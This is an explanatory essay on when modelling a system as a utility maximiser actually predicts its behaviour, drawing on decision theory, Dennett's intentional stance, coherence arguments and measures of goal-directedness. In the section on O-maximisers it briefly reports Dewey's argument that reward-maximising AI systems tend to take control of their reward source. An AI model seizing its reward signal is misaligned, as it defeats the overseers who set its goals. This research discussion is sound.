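# When a simple utility-maximiser model predicts a system's behaviour

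## What it means to model a system as a utility maximiser

A utility-maximiser model is a hypothesis that a system, given its beliefs and the actions open to it, does whatever scores highest on some numerical scale of outcomes. Economists use such models for consumers and firms, biologists for foraging animals, and computer scientists for programs and robots. The models leave out the mechanism that produces the behaviour. They sometimes still predict the behaviour very well, but sometimes they only redescribe what the system has already done in terms of goals.

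Suppose a chess engine has a forced mate in three, meaning that it can deliver checkmate within three moves whatever the opponent does. A spectator who cannot read the engine's code can still predict the mate by assuming that the engine wants to win and knows the legal moves. If two lines of play both force mate, the spectator may not know which move comes next but can still predict that the engine will win. If the power supply fails, these assumptions no longer help predict what the computer does, and the spectator needs to know something about electricity instead.

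### The parts of the model

The *system* is whatever someone is trying to predict, here the engine. Its *environment* is everything outside it that determines its observations and the results of its actions, such as the opponent and the clock. An *observation* is an input the system receives, such as the opponent's last move. The *action set* contains the actions available to the system at a given moment, here the legal moves in the current position. A *policy* is the full rule linking the system's observations to its actions, including for inputs it never receives. For example, the engine's policy includes its replies in positions that no game will ever reach.

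McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) define these notions precisely in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. At each time step, the system receives one of finitely many sensor values and produces one of finitely many actions, possibly at random. The policy gives the probability of each action after every possible history, and no action can depend on later inputs. The environment is the same kind of object with inputs and outputs swapped, so it receives actions and produces sensor values. The framework imagines a theorist who knows the whole policy and wants to know whether the system behaves like an agent. Someone watching a real engine has only a record of some games and must infer the rest of the policy from it.

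Two more pieces complete the model. A *utility function*, U, is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the system prefers according to the model. The *expected utility* of an action a is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is if the system takes that action:

EU(a) = Σ P(outcome given a) × U(outcome), summed over all outcomes.

The model predicts that the system takes the action in its action set for which this sum is largest, or one of the tied actions if there are several. The probabilities represent the system's beliefs, which may be wrong.

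*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. A walker who takes the umbrella stays dry but has to carry it whatever the weather, while one who leaves it gets wet if it rains and otherwise stays dry with free hands. The entry gives two sets of utilities that rank these three outcomes in the same order.

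| Utility function | Wet | Dry, encumbered | Dry, hands free | EU of taking | EU of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
| U′ | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 |

A walker with U takes the umbrella and a walker with U′ leaves it at home. So predicting the choice requires knowing the sizes of the gaps in utility between the outcomes, as well as their order. With U, the walker takes the umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 1/2, and with U′ only when it exceeds 2/3. Someone who has only watched the walker on days when rain was very likely or very unlikely can't tell which function fits, and so has no basis for predicting what the walker will do when the chance of rain is 0.6.

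Decision theorists also disagree about what "given a" means in the formula, and the reading used can change the prediction. In Newcomb's problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, a chooser can take a closed box alone or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box only if she foresaw that the chooser would take it alone. If "given a" treats the choice as evidence of what the box contains, the formula favours taking only the closed box, because people who do so usually find the million. If it counts only what the choice causes, the formula favours taking both, because the choice can't change what is already in the boxes. Two maximisers with the same utility function can therefore act differently if they use different readings.

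### Where the numbers come from

Nobody can read utilities off a system with an instrument. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to recover them from preferences among lotteries, meaning options that yield outcomes with stated probabilities. Their theorem rests on four axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out in symbols. In ordinary words:

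1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
3. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. Independence: if B is at least as good as A, this remains so after mixing each of them, in the same proportion, with any third lottery.

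The theorem covers a finite set of outcomes and all lotteries over them. A chooser's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if the chooser ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which can differ as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we set the utility of Amsterdam to 0 and Cardiff to 1, then the utility of Bangkok must be 0.75. We can use this one measurement to predict how the person would choose between lotteries they haven't yet been offered. For example, an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.375, so they should prefer a lottery with a 40% chance of Cardiff and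 a 60% chance of Amsterdam, which has an expected utility of 0.4.

Real people's choices do not always fit the model. The French economist Maurice Allais devised a famous counterexample in the early 1950s. In a version with 100 tickets, people first choose between $2,400 for certain and a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many take the certain $2,400. They then choose between a lottery in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 and one in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, with the remaining tickets in each paying nothing. Many of the same people choose the $2,500 lottery. With U($0) set to zero, the first choice implies that 0.34 × U($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × U($2,500), and the second implies the reverse, so no utility function over these sums of money fits both. A defender of the model can reply that winning nothing is a worse outcome for someone who turned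 down a certain $2,400. This is reasonable enough as psychology, but it relies on the same freedom to redefine outcomes that lets every behaviour fit some utility function.

How strong the axioms are also depends on what "preference" means. Many economists take preferences to be just choices or dispositions to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that completeness then holds automatically, since the chooser has to pick something. The theorem also takes the probabilities as given. The statistician Leonard Savage removed that restriction in 1954 by deriving beliefs and utilities together from preferences among acts. But his approach requires preferences even over acts that nobody could perform, such as one that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

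### Stances and as-if models

The axioms do not explain why a machine or an animal should come close to satisfying them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached that question in *Intentional Systems* (1971) by considering how to play against a chess computer. He distinguished three strategies, or stances, that an opponent might use to predict the computer's behaviour.

Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a machine will do from its actual state and the laws of nature, for example that a computer will do nothing because it is not plugged in. In principle one could also work out the computer's next chess move this way, by tracing energy through its circuits, though Dennett thought the labour pointless. The design stance relies on knowing what each part is for and assuming that it works, as when a typist expects the bell to ring near the end of a line. The intentional stance also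 assumes that the design is good. A person playing chess against the computer this way works out the most rational move, given certain goals, the constraints of the game and the information the computer has, and predicts that move.

Dennett called such predictions precarious. The opponent may be mistaken about the machine's goals or information, or those goals may not determine a single best move. The machine may play better than the opponent, who then cannot find the move that the method calls for. A flaw in the program will also produce moves that nobody could foresee from this stance. The stance was still useful because it worked for the best programs of the day, when the alternatives had become unmanageable. Dennett likewise held that attributing beliefs and desires to a system is justified when it helps to explain and predict what the system does. The prediction is calculated the same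 way whether or not the computer "really" has beliefs.

The test is permissive. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (beim Graben, 2018) describes an experiment at Argonne National Laboratory in which physicists floated tiny nickel spheres on water in an alternating magnetic field. The spheres assembled themselves into snakes, and a snake that had picked up a plastic bead as a "head" swam about, collected loose spheres and sped up as it grew. Standard physics explains all of this. A visitor who thinks of the snake as a hungry predator will still correctly predict that it will keep collecting spheres, but will have no idea what happens when someone changes the frequency of the field.

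Dennett granted that the strategy can work for the wrong reasons, but did not think that a better physicist would make it redundant. In a later thought experiment, which beim Graben recounts, Martians predict the closing price on Wall Street from the motions of particles, without thinking of anyone as a buyer or a seller. Dennett thought they would miss objective patterns in human behaviour that show up only from the intentional stance.

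Economists had argued over a similar idea since 1953, when Milton Friedman published an essay on method. According to *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, a later volume that shares the essay's title, it remains the most cited and most controversial work of its kind in twentieth-century economics. Friedman's best-known example is an expert billiard player. One can predict the player's shots very well by supposing that the player knows the formulas for the best direction of travel, judges every angle accurately by eye and calculates almost instantly. Players don't do this, but Friedman trusted the hypothesis because people who couldn't somehow reach much the same result wouldn't be expert players. This is an as-if model, meaning that one judges it by how well it predicts and does not claim that the system computes what the model computes.

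Friedman and Dennett both rely on a process that filters out poor performance. For firms it is competition, since a business that strays too far from maximising its returns tends to lose resources, whatever actually drives its decisions. For animals it is natural selection, and for chess programs it is the work of their designers. Such a process gives reason to expect good performance only in conditions like those in which it operated. Friedman allowed for this by treating a statement of where a formula works as part of the hypothesis. The textbook formula for falling bodies, for example, works for a compact ball dropped from a roof but fails badly for a feather. The billiard-player model needs such a statement too. If the table were tilted slightly and the player were told, someone who really used the formulas would correct for the tilt on the first shot, while someone who relied on trained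 habits would probably miss for a while.

### Describing, predicting and containing

"This system maximises utility" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may be poor evidence for the others.

Modelling a system as a utility maximiser can mean claiming that some utility function describes its recorded behaviour. This is a weak claim. McGregor and colleagues consider simple goals, each of which is to make a certain event as likely as possible. They prove that every system has at least a trivial interpretation in terms of goals and beliefs, and that many have several.

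Modelling a system as a utility maximiser can mean using a utility function to predict behaviour not yet seen. The modeller has to choose the utility function, the beliefs and the action set beforehand, then test them on behaviour that played no part in that choice. In an example from Dennett, an experimenter trains a mouse to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose for food, then moves the bar an inch further away. Two descriptions fit every training trial. "The mouse takes four steps and jabs with its nose" predicts a jab at empty air, while "The mouse wants food and believes that pressing the bar will produce it" predicts a fifth step. The modeller can then count how often each prediction comes true and compare the score with that of a guess.

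Modelling a system as a utility maximiser can also mean claiming that it contains a utility function and searches for the action that scores highest. A traditional chess program comes close to this, since it has a formula for evaluating positions and searches through possible continuations. *Ideal agent*, a reference page by Dovetail, a research group that studies the structure of agents, reserves "utility maximiser" for an algorithm that maximises utility by construction. The page contrasts this with the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which is only about behaviour, and specifically about a collection of separate choices. Several philosophers have cautioned against reading too much into such theorems because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, anyone whose choices fit a maximiser with coherent beliefs also fits some non-maximiser whose beliefs break the laws of probability.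 The fit alone therefore cannot show which description is true.

Containing a utility function does not make a system predictable to someone who has never seen the function, or who cannot tell how far the system's search will get before time runs out. Successful prediction also does not reveal how a system works inside. In Friedman's antitrust example, the assumption that firms will extend their monopoly power by any available means might correctly predict which industries adopt a certain collusive-looking system of delivery prices, yet a prosecutor might find no letters or memoranda that prove a conspiracy. Success can rule out some designs, since a program that wins from millions of positions it has never met cannot be looking up its replies in a short list. Dennett's claim that success from the intentional stance cannot confirm or disconfirm any particular picture of a system's design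 therefore seems too strong. But many quite different designs remain possible, and someone who only needs to know what the system will do next needs to test only the predictive claim.

Whether a utility-maximiser model is a useful predictor depends on four things: the utility functions allowed, the actions available, the environment, and the system's own limits. If the modeller can choose any utility function after seeing the behaviour, the model rules nothing out. If only one or two actions are possible, a correct prediction is easy. Dennett imagined a mathematician strapped into a box with two buttons, marked 35 and 34, and asked for seven times five. Pressing the right button tells an observer little about mathematicians. A model that fits in one environment may have captured a regularity of that environment rather than of the system. The system's limits matter because a chess engine programmed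 with every rule and the goal of winning may still miss a mate in thirty when it has one second left on its clock.

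## Why every behaviour fits some utility function

Take any system whose next action depends only on its history, meaning the observations it has received and the actions it has taken so far. Write π(h) for the action it takes after history h. Now define a utility function over complete histories, from the first step to the last:

U(history) = 1 if the system took the action π(h) at every step, and 0 otherwise.

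A system that follows π gets a utility of 1, whatever its environment does and whatever it believes about that environment. A single departure from π reduces the utility to 0, so π maximises expected utility. The same argument applies to any deterministic policy (one that never chooses at random), so every such policy maximises some utility function. A system that does choose at random maximises a function that gives every history the same utility, because every action is then equally good.

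U needs to score the whole history. Suppose it instead gave one point for each step on which the system followed π, and suppose π tells a robot to walk off a cliff at step ten. A maximiser could refuse, lose one point, and earn many more by surviving to follow π on later steps. Under the all-or-nothing version, the first departure from π loses the entire score, so the robot gains nothing by refusing.

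A rock lies still unless something pushes it, in which case it rolls. This behaviour maximises a utility function U that assigns 1 to histories in which the rock behaves this way and 0 to all others. If we instead model the rock as having no choice, its action set has only one member, so it maximises every utility function.

Suppose a thermostat switches the heating on below 19°C and off above 21°C, and otherwise leaves the switch alone. One utility function that fits gives 1 to histories in which the thermostat did exactly this. A more natural one is higher the closer the room is to 20°C. In an ordinary house the two give similar predictions. But suppose an electrician connects the switch to an air conditioner by mistake. The room cools to 18°C, the thermostat switches "on", the room gets colder still, and the switch stays where it is. The rule-following function predicts this correctly,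 but the temperature function does so only if the modeller also attributes a false belief to the thermostat, that the switch controls a heater.

The success of the rule-following function means very little, though, because writing it down requires already knowing what the thermostat does at 18°C. A record of past behaviour isn't enough, because for each possible next action, some rule agrees with the record and takes that action next, and each such rule has a matching utility function. The claim that a system maximises some utility function therefore rules out no behaviour. A program that used U to choose its actions would first have to work out π(h) to see which action scores 1, and then choose that same action.

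### From O-maximisers to money pumps

In 2011, Daniel Dewey compared two kinds of agent while studying how to give very capable AI systems acceptable goals. Reward maximisers try to increase a signal that reaches them from outside, while what he called O-maximisers apply a utility function to their whole history of interaction. He argued that reward maximisers characteristically go wrong by taking control of the source of the reward. He also showed that O-maximisers have no characteristic behaviour, since the construction above turns any agent into an O-maximiser.

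Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, later used the same construction against *coherence arguments*. These usually start from a money pump, in which someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny to swap any fruit for one they prefer. Starting with an apple, they pay to swap it for a cherry, then the cherry for a banana, then the banana for an apple. They end up with the same fruit and three fewer pennies, and the cycle can repeat. The conclusion is that a system which avoids such losses must act like an expected-utility maximiser. Some readers then infer that a sufficiently capable AI system will pursue goals in the world.

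Shah's reply targets that last inference. According to AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, he begins by observing, as others had before him, that any behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility, even that of a creature that just twitches. So proving that a system will look like a utility maximiser doesn't prove that it will do anything more purposeful than twitch. Richard Ngo reviewed the dispute in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) and concluded that Shah was broadly correct, but that the issue was more complicated than Shah had made it. The construction leaves open the separate, empirical question of whether training or competition pushes capable systems towards coherence.

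### Goals that single out one policy

In this construction, U refers to the system's own actions. A stronger result does not rely on this, because its goal is an event in the environment.

McGregor and colleagues describe a theorist who knows a system's whole policy and attributes a *teleo-environment* to it. This is an imagined environment, which receives the system's actions and returns sensor values, plus a success signal that the system does not observe. At each step the signal goes off with a probability that depends on everything that has happened so far. A policy is optimal for the teleo-environment if no other policy is more likely to set off the signal at least once. The imagined environment represents the system's beliefs and the signal represents its goal, but neither has to match the system's real surroundings.

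Some of these attributions are empty. If the signal goes off at every step whatever the system does, every policy is optimal. A stricter requirement is that the teleo-environment *specify* the policy, meaning that no other policy is optimal. Someone who knew such a teleo-environment could work out everything the system would do. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that a policy can be specified in this way if and only if it is deterministic.

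A random policy is never the only optimal policy. Suppose a system tosses a coin to decide whether to turn left or right, and succeeds with probability p on the left and q on the right. Its overall chance of success is (p + q)/2. If p and q differ, always taking the better turn does better. If they are equal, always turning left does just as well. More generally, any random policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, and its chance of success is a weighted average of theirs, so at least one of them does at least as well.

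To see why every deterministic policy passes, imagine an environment that can send any sensor value at any step. As long as the system sticks to the policy, the signal goes off with probability 1/2 at each step. After one wrong action it never goes off again. A system that always sticks to the policy succeeds sooner or later with probability 1. A system that might depart from it at the third step has some chance of reaching that step without having succeeded, and if it then departs it never will, so its overall chance is below 1. (A signal that was certain to go off at the first step would not work, because nothing the system did afterwards could matter.)

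On this attribution, the system wants an ordinary event in the world, and only its beliefs are strange. A thermostat, for example, would have to believe that after one late click it has no chance of success. To give the model content, the modeller therefore has to restrict the system's beliefs as well as ban utility functions that refer to its own actions.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem constrains the utility function much more tightly, but it starts from preferences among lotteries with stated probabilities. Here the theorist starts from behaviour alone, so changing the attributed beliefs can compensate for changing the attributed goal. McGregor and colleagues note that very different teleo-environments can specify the same policy.

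Requiring that the beliefs develop sensibly over time doesn't exclude the silly attributions either, at least for systems without limits on memory or computation. If a policy is optimal for some teleo-environment, then after any observations and actions that could occur, the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of the same teleo-environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence, except that it also assumes success has not happened yet.

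McGregor and colleagues explain the oddity with an example. A system's first step either succeeds, with probability 0.9, and puts it in situation X, or fails and puts it in situation Y. The system can't detect which situation it is in. In X it would need action A to succeed again, and in Y it needs action B to succeed for the first time. An observer would bet on X, but the optimal policy takes B, as if the system were certain it was in Y, because the system has something left to gain only in Y.

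If being an agent just means being optimal for some teleo-environment, agents have no distinctive behaviour that an observer could test for. McGregor and colleagues call their theorem a no-go theorem "in a sense". They present the conclusion fairly cautiously, as a challenge that any behavioural test would have to overcome. They also admit that their framework gives no way to judge one attribution better than another, and they doubt that it would often be fruitful to explain a real system's behaviour by supposing it believes it must act exactly as it does.

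The second admission seems more important for prediction than the theorem. The theorist already knows the whole policy, so there is nothing left to predict. An observer who knows only part of a policy can use a utility-maximiser model to predict the rest only after ruling out most utility functions and beliefs.

### Fruit and lottery tickets

Suppose that Ana has an apple and $10. She pays $1 to swap the apple for an orange, and later pays another $1 to swap the orange back. If her utility depends only on the fruit and the money she holds, the trades imply that

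U(orange, $9) ≥ U(apple, $10) and U(apple, $8) ≥ U(orange, $9).

Together, these imply that an apple and $8 is at least as good for her as an apple and $10. An observer who is confident that Ana prefers more money to less, given the same fruit, can conclude that no utility function over fruit and money fits her trades. Without that confidence, the observer can't rule out a utility function, because the trades fit one in which Ana doesn't care about money.

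Now let her utility depend on the time of day as well. Say each dollar is worth 1 unit to her, an orange at noon is worth 3 units more than an apple at noon, and an apple at six is worth 3 units more than an orange at six. If she makes the first trade at noon and the second at six, she gains 2 units each time and will do the same tomorrow. The trader earns $2 a day from her in either case, so we can't tell from the trader's earnings whether Ana is being money-pumped or is paying for something she values.

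A model whose utility function depends on time can still make testable predictions. The noon-and-six function predicts that Ana will trade again tomorrow and that she will refuse to pay $4, and either prediction could turn out wrong. But if the modeller may give each fruit a new value at every minute of every day, the model still fits the two trades but predicts nothing about the third.

The Allais choices can be fitted in the same way. If U($0) is zero, a person who takes the certain $2,400 in the first question must have a ratio U($2,500)/U($2,400) below 34/33, or about 1.030. If the same person prefers 33 tickets for $2,500 to 34 tickets for $2,400 in the second question, the ratio must be above 34/33. If utility may also depend on the time, the ratio can be 1.02 when they answer the first question and 1.04 when they answer the second, so both choices fit one utility function.

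There is a less obvious way to lose the conflict. Suppose the experimenter raises both prizes in the second question by a dollar, to $2,401 and $2,501. Then this function of money fits both choices:

| Amount | $0 | $2,400 | $2,401 | $2,500 | $2,501 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0 | 1 | 1.0001 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

This function always assigns more utility to more money, so it breaks no rule so far. It is still absurd, because the last dollar adds as much utility as the hundred before it. But excluding it requires an assumption about how utility changes with money, and the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms contain none. The original experiment produces a contradiction only because both questions use the same sums of money.

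### When a class of functions rules something out

These cases suggest considering the whole class of utility functions from which the modeller may choose. A class constrains behaviour in a situation only if, for every function in the class, the system's choice of action affects how much expected utility it can attain.

If the class contains even one function for which the actions make no difference, the modeller can pick that function. Every action then ties for best, so whatever the system does counts as maximising. The rock has only one action, so it counts as maximising whichever class the modeller chooses. The constant function, which gives every outcome the same number, makes every action tie in every situation. It belongs to almost any class that one would naturally write down. The linear functions of money, for instance, include the one with a slope of zero. The modeller therefore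 has to exclude the constant function deliberately.

A class of utility functions can rule out an action only if the choice matters under every function in the class, but this is not sufficient. Suppose a box has two buttons, one for a red light and one for a green light, and the class contains two functions, one higher for red and the other higher for green. The choice matters under both functions, but whichever button the system presses, one of them fits. To rule out an action, the class must contain no function under which that action is best. Often we have to apply this test to several choices together. In the Allais questions, for example, utility functions of money allow either answer to each question alone, but rule out the popular combination of answers.

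A class of utility functions can be informative even if the preferences it describes are strange. Suppose a system cares only about the denominator of its bank balance, written in dollars as a fraction in lowest terms, and prefers larger denominators. If it has 3/4 of a dollar and can either halve or double this, halving gives 3/8 and doubling gives 3/2, so every function in the class ranks halving higher. The class therefore makes the definite and quite surprising prediction that the system will halve its money. How informative a class is depends on how its functions rank the available actions.

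### Utility over states of the world

We can narrow the class of utility functions by letting utility depend only on the state of the world at a given moment, not on the system's own actions. This rules out the thermostat's rule-following function but keeps the one that favours 20°C. Ngo discusses a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. The traveller has wasted $150 if utility depends only on which city they are in, but not necessarily if it depends on the whole journey, since they may like going in circles.

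This restriction excludes some reasonable goals. Ngo's example is an author who wants to write a book that at least one person will read every year for the next thousand years. A snapshot can't show whether the author has succeeded, because records of earlier readers may be lost or forged.

I think most modellers would find it a worse problem that the world never returns to quite the same state. The traveller comes home older and with memories of the trip. A function over complete states can treat San Francisco before the trip and San Francisco after it as unrelated outcomes, so travelling in a circle no longer shows any inconsistency. To prevent this, the modeller must decide which differences count. This usually causes no trouble with people, because we have a fair idea of what they care about and can ignore details such as the exact position of the sun. We may lack that understanding of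 an unfamiliar system. Ngo later added a note that he was no longer confident in the essay's two definitions of coherence, though he stood by its general argument.

The teleo-environments showed that the beliefs also need a restriction. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) assign a belief to each internal state of a machine. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of a decision problem in which the chooser sees only part of the situation.) When the machine receives an input and moves to a new internal state, the belief assigned to that state must be the one that Bayes' rule yields from the old belief and the input. The machine's outputs must also be the best ones, given those beliefs and the attributed goal. The beliefs may be wrong about the real environment as long as they are consistent.

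This does constrain a machine with many internal states. But it requires knowing how the machine works inside, which Biehl and Virgo acknowledge is a strong assumption, and it allows no approximate reasoning. It also doesn't exclude the rock, which can be treated as a machine with one internal state and a belief about a world that has only one possible state, so that it has nothing to learn or get wrong.

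### Smooth utility over lasting resources

Economics textbooks narrow the class differently. They usually assume that utility depends on a few lasting resources, such as money or food, that it changes gradually with the amount of each, and that the resources stay about as valuable from one day to the next. Ana's trades and the Allais choices with the extra dollar then become informative again. If each further dollar adds no more utility than the one before, the ratio U($2,501)/U($2,401) can't be higher than U($2,500)/U($2,400). The popular answers require the first ratio to be above 34/33 and the second to be below it, so no such function fits them.

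"Smooth" has to include a limit on how fast utility can change, because a smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points, including the five in the table above, if it may be steep enough. The modeller must choose that limit, and the right one differs from one chooser to another. Take a gambler who has $400 and owes $500 by midnight. The step from $499 to $500 may matter more than all the steps before it, which would make an unfair bet that might pay $100 worth taking. A modeller who assumes that utility changes gradually will predict a refusal, and will then have to call the bet irrational when the gambler takes it.

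The choice of resources raises the same difficulty. A model that includes only money cannot account for a collector who pays $50 for a $1 banknote with an interesting serial number. Adding banknotes to the list of resources fixes this case, but adding a resource each time a prediction fails leads back to the rule-following function. The restriction works well when the modeller has independent evidence about what the system values, and much of the model's predictive power then comes from that evidence.

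### Shorter descriptions

Penalising description length seems to avoid the need for such evidence. Among the utility functions that fit, the modeller prefers the one that the shortest computer program can specify. The rule-following function for a chess engine apparently has to include the engine's reply to every position, whereas "win the game" takes only a few lines.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this contrast is misleading. They asked whether an observer could infer what people want from what they do, given that people are not fully rational. They divide a policy into a reward function, which scores each action in each state, and a *planner*, the procedure that turns the reward function into actions. Many combinations produce the same policy. In one trivial combination, the reward function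 gives 1 to the action the policy takes in each state and 0 to every other action, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.

They argue that this trivial combination is among the shortest possible. Any planner and reward function that produce the policy also describe it, since running the planner on the reward function reproduces the policy. So no combination can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy, and a few more lines of code turn that description into the trivial combination. In the chess case, the trivial reward function need not list any positions. It can be "score 1 for the move that a search for a win would choose", which is barely longer than the goal of winning plus the search.

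The same reasoning shows that description length can't distinguish a person who pursues a goal from one who has the opposite goal and always does the worst thing for it. Reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour the same and adds almost nothing to the length of the description.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the combination people would call reasonable is longer than the trivial ones. It has to include how biased a person is and in which situations, for example why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People don't even agree on what counts as a mistake. When the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the Allais choices in 1974, people disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

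This is a bigger problem for learning a person's goals than for predicting their next action. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and can therefore predict every action. An observer with only a partial record can still extend it using the shortest description that fits. If several short descriptions yield the same policy, they give the same predictions, regardless of which one contains the real goal. The choice between them starts to matter when the actions have new effects, as with the thermostat connected to the air conditioner. The trivial reward function then predicts the old action in each state, while a function over temperatures predicts a new one.

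A more serious problem for prediction is that description length depends on the programming language. The lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one into the other. But that constant can be arbitrarily large, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a language could be designed so that the single character "0" stands for whichever combination its designer favours. Ordinary languages are not designed this way, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

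Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI misbehave drastically. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions in the chosen language, and takes the action that does best on average. They also proved that every policy is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in some. This is another way in which a very broad class makes every policy optimal.

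Prediction alone is less sensitive to the choice of language, because the constant does not grow with the amount of evidence and a long enough record will outweigh it. With a short record, the language may determine which hypothesis is favoured. Under the usual weighting, each extra bit of length halves a hypothesis's initial probability, so a difference of 20 bits, less than three characters of ordinary computer text, gives odds of about a million to one. But ten choices between two options can shift the odds between a perfect predictor and a coin toss by a factor of at most 1,024.

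## Measuring how much a utility function helps prediction

A class of utility functions can rule out some behaviour and still predict the rest badly. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how well a utility function predicts a system's behaviour. It converts the utility function into a probability for each action the system might take, then compares these probabilities with a uniform guess, which gives every available action the same probability. The resulting score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is a quantitative version of Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

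### Scoring a forecast

Suppose an observer gives a probability to each available action before the system acts. The observer's score, measured in *nats*, is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the action the system takes. A forecast that gave this action probability 1 scores 0, one that gave it 1/2 scores −0.69, and one that gave it 1/10 scores −2.30. A forecast that scores one nat more than another gave the actual behaviour e (about 2.72) times as much probability, and one that scores 0.69 nats more gave it twice as much. Scores for successive actions add up, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition.

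This rule penalises overconfidence severely. A strict utility-maximiser model gives probability 0 to every action except the best ones. If the system takes any other action even once, the model scores minus infinity, even if it predicted the previous thousand actions correctly. So the model has to give some probability to mistakes.

### From a utility function to a score

MacDermott and colleagues explain their method with the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of a small grid. A block of cheese lies to its left or its right, with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is, then moves towards it with probability 0.8 and away from it otherwise.

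The modeller first picks a *decision variable*, here the direction the mouse moves, and a *target variable* that the mouse may care about, here whether it gets the cheese. The modeller also picks a utility function over the target, say +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

The modeller next works out how a mouse with this utility function would behave at each level of competence. Its expected utility could be anything from −1, if it always missed the cheese, to +1, if it always got it. For each value in this range, the modeller takes the most random policy that attains it. For example, an expected utility of 0.6 means getting the cheese 80% of the time, and the most random way to do this is to succeed 80% of the time on each side. Always succeeding when the cheese is on the right and succeeding 60% of the time when it is on the left would give the same expected utility, but would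 be less random. Randomness here means *entropy*, which measures how badly even an observer who knew the policy would score on average. Choosing the policy with the highest entropy avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond how well it does.

For a single decision, all these policies have the same form:

P(a) = exp(β × EU(a)) / Σ exp(β × EU(a′)), summed over all available actions a′.

The rationality parameter β (beta) sets how reliably the modelled mouse chooses the best action. When β is zero, the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows, it comes closer to always choosing the best action.

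The modeller then looks for the beta that best predicts the real mouse, which turns out to be log 2, or about 0.69. The exponential is then 2 for moving towards the cheese and 1/2 for moving away, so the model gives a probability of 2/2.5 = 0.8 to moving towards it. The model's average score is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.

Finally, the modeller subtracts the score of a uniform guess, which is log(1/2) = −0.69, so the predictive gain is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats per choice. If the mouse always got the cheese, the best beta would be infinite, the model would score 0, and the gain would be 0.69 nats.

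A gain of 0.19 nats per choice is small, but over 100 choices it adds up to about 19 nats. The model then typically assigns the mouse's behaviour more than a hundred million times the probability that guessing does.

Because the modeller fits beta to the behaviour, its size means little without the scale of the utility function. Doubling the utilities of getting and missing the cheese, from +1 and −1 to +2 and −2, halves the best beta and leaves the predictions unchanged. If beta were fixed in advance, the predictions would depend on the scale. With beta set to 1, the model of a mouse that always gets the cheese scores −0.13 under the original utilities and −0.018 under the doubled ones, although both describe the same preferences.

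To find the best beta, the modeller raises it whenever the real system earns more utility than the model predicts, and lowers it whenever the system earns less. When a system makes several decisions in a row, the calculation works backwards from the last one. It values each later situation at

(1/β) × log Σ exp(β × value of a), summed over the actions a available there.

This is a smoothed version of taking the best action's value, and it approaches that value as beta grows.

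At the best beta, the model's expected utility matches the system's, but the model may miss other regularities in the system's behaviour. For example, the lopsided mouse always succeeds on the right and succeeds 60% of the time on the left. Its expected utility is 0.6, so the best beta is again log 2 and the gain is again 0.19 nats. An observer who noticed the lopsidedness would gain 0.36 nats per choice, nearly twice as much. A mouse that always goes right is perfectly predictable, but the cheese model gains nothing on it because the mouse gets the cheese only half the time.

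### How high the score can go

Multiplying the utilities by any nonzero number leaves the score unchanged, even if the number is negative, because beta can be negative too. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese therefore scores 0.69, the same as one that always gets it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. For prediction, the unsigned score seems better, since knowing that a mouse avoids cheese helps an observer predict its behaviour just as much as knowing that it seeks cheese.

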